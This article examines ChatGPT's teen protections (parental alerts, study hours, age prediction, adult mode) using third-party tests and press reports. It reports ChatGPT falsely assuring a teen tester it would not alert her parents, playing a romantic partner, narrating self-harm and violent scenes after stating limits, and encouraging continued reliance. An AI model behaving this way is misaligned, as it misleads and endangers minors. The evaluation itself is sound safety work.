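The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation because the accounts linked for longer had produced no alerts either. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, wrote that the failures continued "well beyond that window". Geoffrey Fowler, a former technology columnist at the Washington Post, was defending his employer's work, since Common Sense Media had hired him as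 the institute's head of public engagement.

The institute has not said how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark. That number would do the most to settle the argument, because two accounts with no alert would be weak evidence and ten would be strong.

OpenAI's help page from the summer did not mention that alerts could be delayed. OpenAI added a warning only after reviewing the institute's draft, and the page now states that alerts may take "up to a few hours" to become available. Some parents will link accounts because something has frightened them that evening, and until the autumn OpenAI had not told them that they might not get alerts that night.

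#### What sets off an alert

The institute concluded that alerts depend on a build-up of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one of them is. If so, a teenager who first mentions suicide after months of using ChatGPT for homework may be no better protected than the testers were.

That is possible, but the test can't establish it. The two accounts that produced alerts were on paid plans and had probably been linked for longer, while the new accounts were free. The dates also fit the theory poorly. The institute's image of the later self-harm alert is from 28 August, three days after its second round of testing began, which is too soon for the account to have built up weeks of history unless it was already in use. Some of the eating-disorder conversations may also have taken place before 10 September, when OpenAI had not yet switched on those alerts.

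The test establishes the narrower but still serious point that a teenager on a newly linked account can talk openly about suicide for up to an hour without a parent hearing of it.

### A default, not a lock

OpenAI and the testers also disagreed about study hours, though they agreed on what happened in the tests. During the hours a parent has chosen, new chats start in study mode, which gives hints and questions instead of finished work. The institute found that a "Show me the answer" option appeared in 43% of replies on a linked 13-year-old's account. A teen could also quickly leave study mode, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it.

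OpenAI told Fried that the exit was intentional, and that it had consulted education experts and teenagers and chosen a flexible design over a hard lock. Its help page describes study hours accurately, as the institute acknowledged. But quiet hours, the setting listed next to it, does block ChatGPT, and a parent could easily expect study hours to do the same. Quiet hours worked better in the tests, although a teen could defeat it by changing a setting on the device. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told Fried that the August launch felt like "a marketing announcement" without the engineering to support it. That criticism seems fairer of the alerts than of study hours, which worked as OpenAI designed it.

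### Families the alerts miss, and families they could harm

Many critics object to relying on parents at all. In *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls* (2025), the Spark & Stitch Institute, which advises families on technology, welcomed the settings but complained that companies had left online safety to families for too long. Parents have to learn new tools for every app, and strict settings on one app have no effect on others. Olson (2025), a Bloomberg columnist, had warned a week before the launch that much would depend on whether the controls were easy to use.

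Few families are likely to use the controls. Torney and Radesky wrote that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them. They also said they did not know how many ChatGPT accounts had been linked.

The parents who link their accounts are also unlikely to be a random sample. Parents who don't know anything is wrong, like the Raines, have little reason to send an invitation, yet an alert would help them most.

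OpenAI responded in September 2025 that parental controls were the most effective option until age prediction was ready. ChatGPT now applies its under-18 experience without any action by a parent, but parents still need a linked account to receive alerts. The institute wants OpenAI either to offer some kind of notice or support to unlinked families, or to require teenagers to link their accounts to use ChatGPT.

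Compulsory linking would reach more parents, but some parents are dangerous to their children. One of the institute's four test characters was a 14-year-old with an abusive father, and she said during the test that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, as it did for the other three characters. It did not discuss whether this father should have been alerted, though a good reviewer might have hesitated to contact him.

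Teens must consent to the link with a parent's account, which gives them some protection and is a reason to prefer the alerts OpenAI built to the pledge Altman made. But a controlling parent can insist on the link and will be notified if the teen removes it. Adults have a better option in Trusted Contact, a separate feature that lets them choose the one person OpenAI may notify about a suicide risk. Giving teenagers a similar choice, perhaps of a relative or school counsellor, would help those who can't safely turn to a parent.

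False alarms can also do harm. A mistaken message about suicide could frighten a family and weaken trust between a teenager and their parents. OpenAI accepted this risk at launch, writing that it was "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. As with routing, most flags are likely to be wrong, and human reviewers are meant to filter those out. But review adds delay and lets strangers read a teenager's most private messages.

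OpenAI had said it would rather risk a false alarm than fail to alert a parent, but in the institute's tests it mostly failed to send alerts. This could be because the reviewers set a high bar for alerts, because the software passes them too little to review, or because of the linking delay. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it sends, how many flags its reviewers reject or how long they take.

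Alerts also raise the question of how much a parent should learn from them. Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls* described OpenAI as trying to strike a tricky balance between teenagers' safety and their privacy. Withholding the transcript seems right, since teenagers who expect a parent to read everything may stop asking for help. The institute wants alerts to include the time of the conversation and some further detail. Including the time, at least, would reveal almost nothing and would let a parent know whether the danger arose an hour ago or three days ago.

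Teenagers also need accurate information about the alerts. In September 2026, on a linked account with alerts turned on, ChatGPT assured a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents. OpenAI, not the chatbot, sends the alerts, but a teenager deciding how much to disclose would not think of that distinction.

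## Predicting which users are under 18

Parental controls cover only teenagers who agree to link their accounts. OpenAI uses age prediction to try to protect the rest. A model estimates whether an account's owner is under 18 based on the account's history and use. If the model classifies the owner as under 18, ChatGPT applies stricter rules without a parent having to do anything.

### Altman's three principles

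In his post of 16 September 2025, Altman based the plan on three principles and admitted that they conflict. One was privacy. He argued that people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a doctor or a lawyer, so those conversations should have the same legal protection. He said OpenAI was developing security features to keep chats private even from its own staff, with some exceptions. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and people might review the worst cases, such as a threat to someone's life.

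He also wanted wide freedom for adults, who should be able to get flirtatious talk or help with a short story that depicts a suicide if they ask for it. For teenagers, he put safety ahead of both privacy and freedom, so ChatGPT would refuse both requests from a 15-year-old.

OpenAI's teen protections only work if it can tell teenagers from adults. With one set of rules for everyone, either adults would lose the freedom Altman promised them or teenagers would lose the protection. Asking for a date of birth is not enough, because a 14-year-old can type in any year. So OpenAI has to analyse how adults use ChatGPT to find the minority of users who are under 18, and it asks some adults for proof of age. Altman called asking for an ID "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worthwhile.

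His comparison with doctors and lawyers doesn't settle whether it is. Legal privilege mainly stops courts and other outsiders from obtaining what a client said, so it would not limit what OpenAI itself works out from a user's habits.

### Privacy critics and child-safety groups

J, the former head of youth policy at Meta, said safety and privacy need not come at each other's expense. Some methods offer both, such as estimating age on the user's own device or proving it cryptographically. J was warier of OpenAI's method because it relies on behavioural signals that "edge closer to surveillance", though collecting fewer would let more young teens go undetected. J added that ChatGPT lacks the credit card checks and app store gates that other platforms can rely on, so prediction is its first safeguard.

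The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that age gates create "dangerous new forms of surveillance, censorship and exclusion". It was criticising laws that require age checks, not OpenAI's system, but part of its argument also applies to adults who have to prove their age to ChatGPT. Jason Kelley of the EFF, quoted in *The price of ChatGPT's erotic chat?* (2025) by the security firm Malwarebytes, said that people who hand over this kind of information can't know what the company checking it does with their data. Malwarebytes also worried that age checks built for sexual content would spread to forums on reproductive health or LGBTQ+ issues.

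Child-safety groups mostly want OpenAI to go further. Torney and Radesky supported a separate experience for minors in principle, but asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to treat all users as underage until they verify that they are adults. That would catch nearly every teen who lies about their age, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to submit a selfie or an ID, or use the teen version of ChatGPT.

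Age prediction is a compromise between these positions. Most adults never have to prove their age, but OpenAI gets some people's ages wrong. Whether the compromise is a good one depends mainly on how many people it misjudges.

### How the system works

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI has not explained how much weight each signal carries.

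Users who say at sign-up that they are under 18 get the under-18 experience automatically. For others, the prediction can override the date of birth they gave, and it can change as the account's history grows. When the model moves an adult account into the under-18 experience, the account stays open and its owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. In the under-18 experience, ChatGPT applies much the same content rules as it does to a linked teen's account, including limits on depictions of self-harm, and shows no ads.

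OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), which it published alongside Altman's post, that it would "take the safer route" and apply the under-18 rules if it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. It repeated the promise in January.

Adults mistakenly classified as under 18 can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. OpenAI does receive a date of birth or an estimated age. Early in the year, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* had described it receiving only a yes or no. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticized OpenAI for calling the check "fast" and "simple" while avoiding plain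 terms such as "biometrics" and "facial recognition".

OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age. An adult who dislikes having their habits analysed can therefore end the analysis by verifying once, though OpenAI doesn't offer verification to every account. If OpenAI wrongly decides that a linked teen has turned 18, the parent can't correct the mistake, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. Only the teen can verify their age, and a teen who is pleased to lose the restrictions has little reason to do so.

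### The Under-18 Principles and ChatGPT for Teens

In December 2025 OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. They rest on four commitments, which the company restated in OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026):

- put teen safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- encourage teens to seek support in the real world
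- treat teens as teens
- be transparent by setting clear expectations

The first commitment repeats Altman's ranking. In *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the third meant not talking down to teenagers while still keeping unsuitable material away from them. OpenAI also argued that keeping teens off AI until adulthood would be like telling an earlier generation to stay off the internet.

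ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the model classifies as under 18. Besides the study hours and eating-disorder alerts, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced reminders for teens who seem to be taking shortcuts with homework, prompts to take a break, and warnings before they upload sensitive images. OpenAI also began publishing under-18 safety test results in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models.

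The Under-18 Principles had already restricted romantic roleplay. The update also barred ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings or consciousness. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay that her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the chatbot.

Child-safety experts liked parts of the plan but wanted proof. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, objected that nothing held OpenAI accountable if the protections failed, and said trusting companies had not worked with social media. He also argued that protections work better when they are on by default than when parents have to find them. OpenAI has partly accepted this. O'Leary said the aim was to make ChatGPT safe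 for teens "even if you don't use parental controls". Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, favoured the eating-disorder alerts because involving the family is one of the most effective treatments for adolescents.

Torney and Radesky saw a conflict within ChatGPT. Teens can make its tone warmer and more enthusiastic, and a warm voice can affect them emotionally regardless of what the chatbot says about its own nature.

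The Youth AI Safety Institute then compared ChatGPT's behaviour with several of these rules.

| Rule or feature | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| No romantic or sexual roleplay | ChatGPT refused open requests, but played a partner when asked "Are you cheating on me?" |
| No first-person violent roleplay, even if it is not graphic | ChatGPT sometimes stated the limit and then narrated the scene anyway |
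| No suggestion that it has feelings | It named a favourite colour and described simulated fears, much as it had in July |
| Homework reminders | They appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 |
| Break reminders | Two appeared in nearly 2,000 prompts |

The homework result was worse than before the launch, when ChatGPT completed about 80% of the assignments. When a tester said that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same words it had used in the summer. Its answers on mental health became shorter but harder to read, with the reading level rising from about eighth grade to tenth grade on matched prompts. The institute found no detectable difference between ChatGPT's answers to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

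The lapse over a favourite colour is unlikely to hurt anyone by itself. ChatGPT also declined to act out a scene in which a woman threatens to harm herself, then continued the scene in its next sentence. That lapse is more serious because Altman had promised that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teens, even in fiction.

### How often it gets ages wrong

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. If that rate held for all of them, OpenAI would be treating about 12 million minors a week as adults.

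The real number could be much lower, because teens who give their true age get the stricter rules anyway. Suppose that half of the 100 million do so. If the 12% applies only to the other half, the system misses about 6 million. But the 12% could also be an average over all minors, including the honest ones, whom the system should rarely miss. The total would then still be 12 million, nearly all from the 50 million who lied, so the system would be missing about 24% of the group it was built to catch. It is unclear from the reports which group OpenAI measured, and "at times" suggests that the rate varied.

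TechRadar reported that ChatGPT had also wrongly placed a number of adults, including long-standing subscribers, in the teen setting. One user threatened to cancel and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. These complaints show that the error occurs but not how often. In August, Torney told Engadget that OpenAI had not published its false-positive or false-negative rates.

Even a small false-positive rate would affect many people. If ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, 100 million of them minors, and the model caught 88% of the minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults (an invented figure), it would flag 88 million minors and 45 million adults. About a third of its flags would be wrong. Flags for suicidal planning would be wrong far more often, because people in acute danger are much rarer than teenagers. OpenAI's promise to apply the under-18 rules when in doubt means accepting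 more wrongly flagged adults in order to miss fewer teens.

#### Accounts registered as 19

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested that promise in 2026. Its testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. Some said outright that they were 13.

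ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts to the under-18 experience or ask for proof of age. Its replies acknowledged that the user was a minor and sometimes correctly gave the age as 13. The institute worried that parents would take such replies as a sign that the protections were on.

This result would be unlikely if the system missed 12% of teens at random, since it would then miss three out of three only about twice in a thousand attempts. The system may do much worse with teens who register as adults, because the age a user gives is one of its signals. It may also need more than a week of history, or the adult testers may have used the accounts in ways that suggested their real age.

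Even so, the system should not ignore a user who says they are under 18. A user who claims to be 13 might be joking, or might be a child borrowing a parent's account. But OpenAI said it would apply the under-18 rules when it was not confident about a user's age, and it surely can't be confident that someone who talks about middle school for a week and says they are 13 is an adult. OpenAI lists "general topics" among its signals, but the signals may not include what users say about their own age. If they don't, adding those statements would be an obvious improvement, although it would also mean reading adults' conversations more closely.

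### Adult mode

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort users by age. In October 2025, a month after his post on teen safety, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, which followed from his principle of freedom. When critics attacked the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that he also suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

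The plan to allow erotic content for adults, which became known as adult mode, made errors in age prediction more dangerous. ChatGPT's ordinary rules restrict erotic content even for adults, so the restrictions still apply to a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult. With adult mode, the same mistake could give the teenager access to sexual conversations.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside advisers introduced hours before Altman's announcement in October. The members unanimously opposed adult mode. They argued that erotic chat could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, pointing to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode"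 caused concern within OpenAI* relayed the newspaper's description of the council as "furious". OpenAI had already told the members it intended to go ahead.

More accurate age prediction would address only part of the council's objection, because adults can become dependent on a chatbot too. OpenAI staff raised concerns about compulsive use and the chatbot displacing real relationships. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenarios involving children or a lack of consent. It planned to launch with erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video.

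OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March, saying it wanted to focus on other products but still planned to release the feature. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely after investors, staff and advisers objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that OpenAI now wanted to wait for long-term research. In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions on erotic content remained.

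If OpenAI revives the idea, it could require proof of age only from people who ask for erotica. That would stop far more minors than prediction would, and leave other adults alone. Kelley's objection would still apply to those who chose to verify, and they would also be linking their identity to an especially sensitive kind of conversation.
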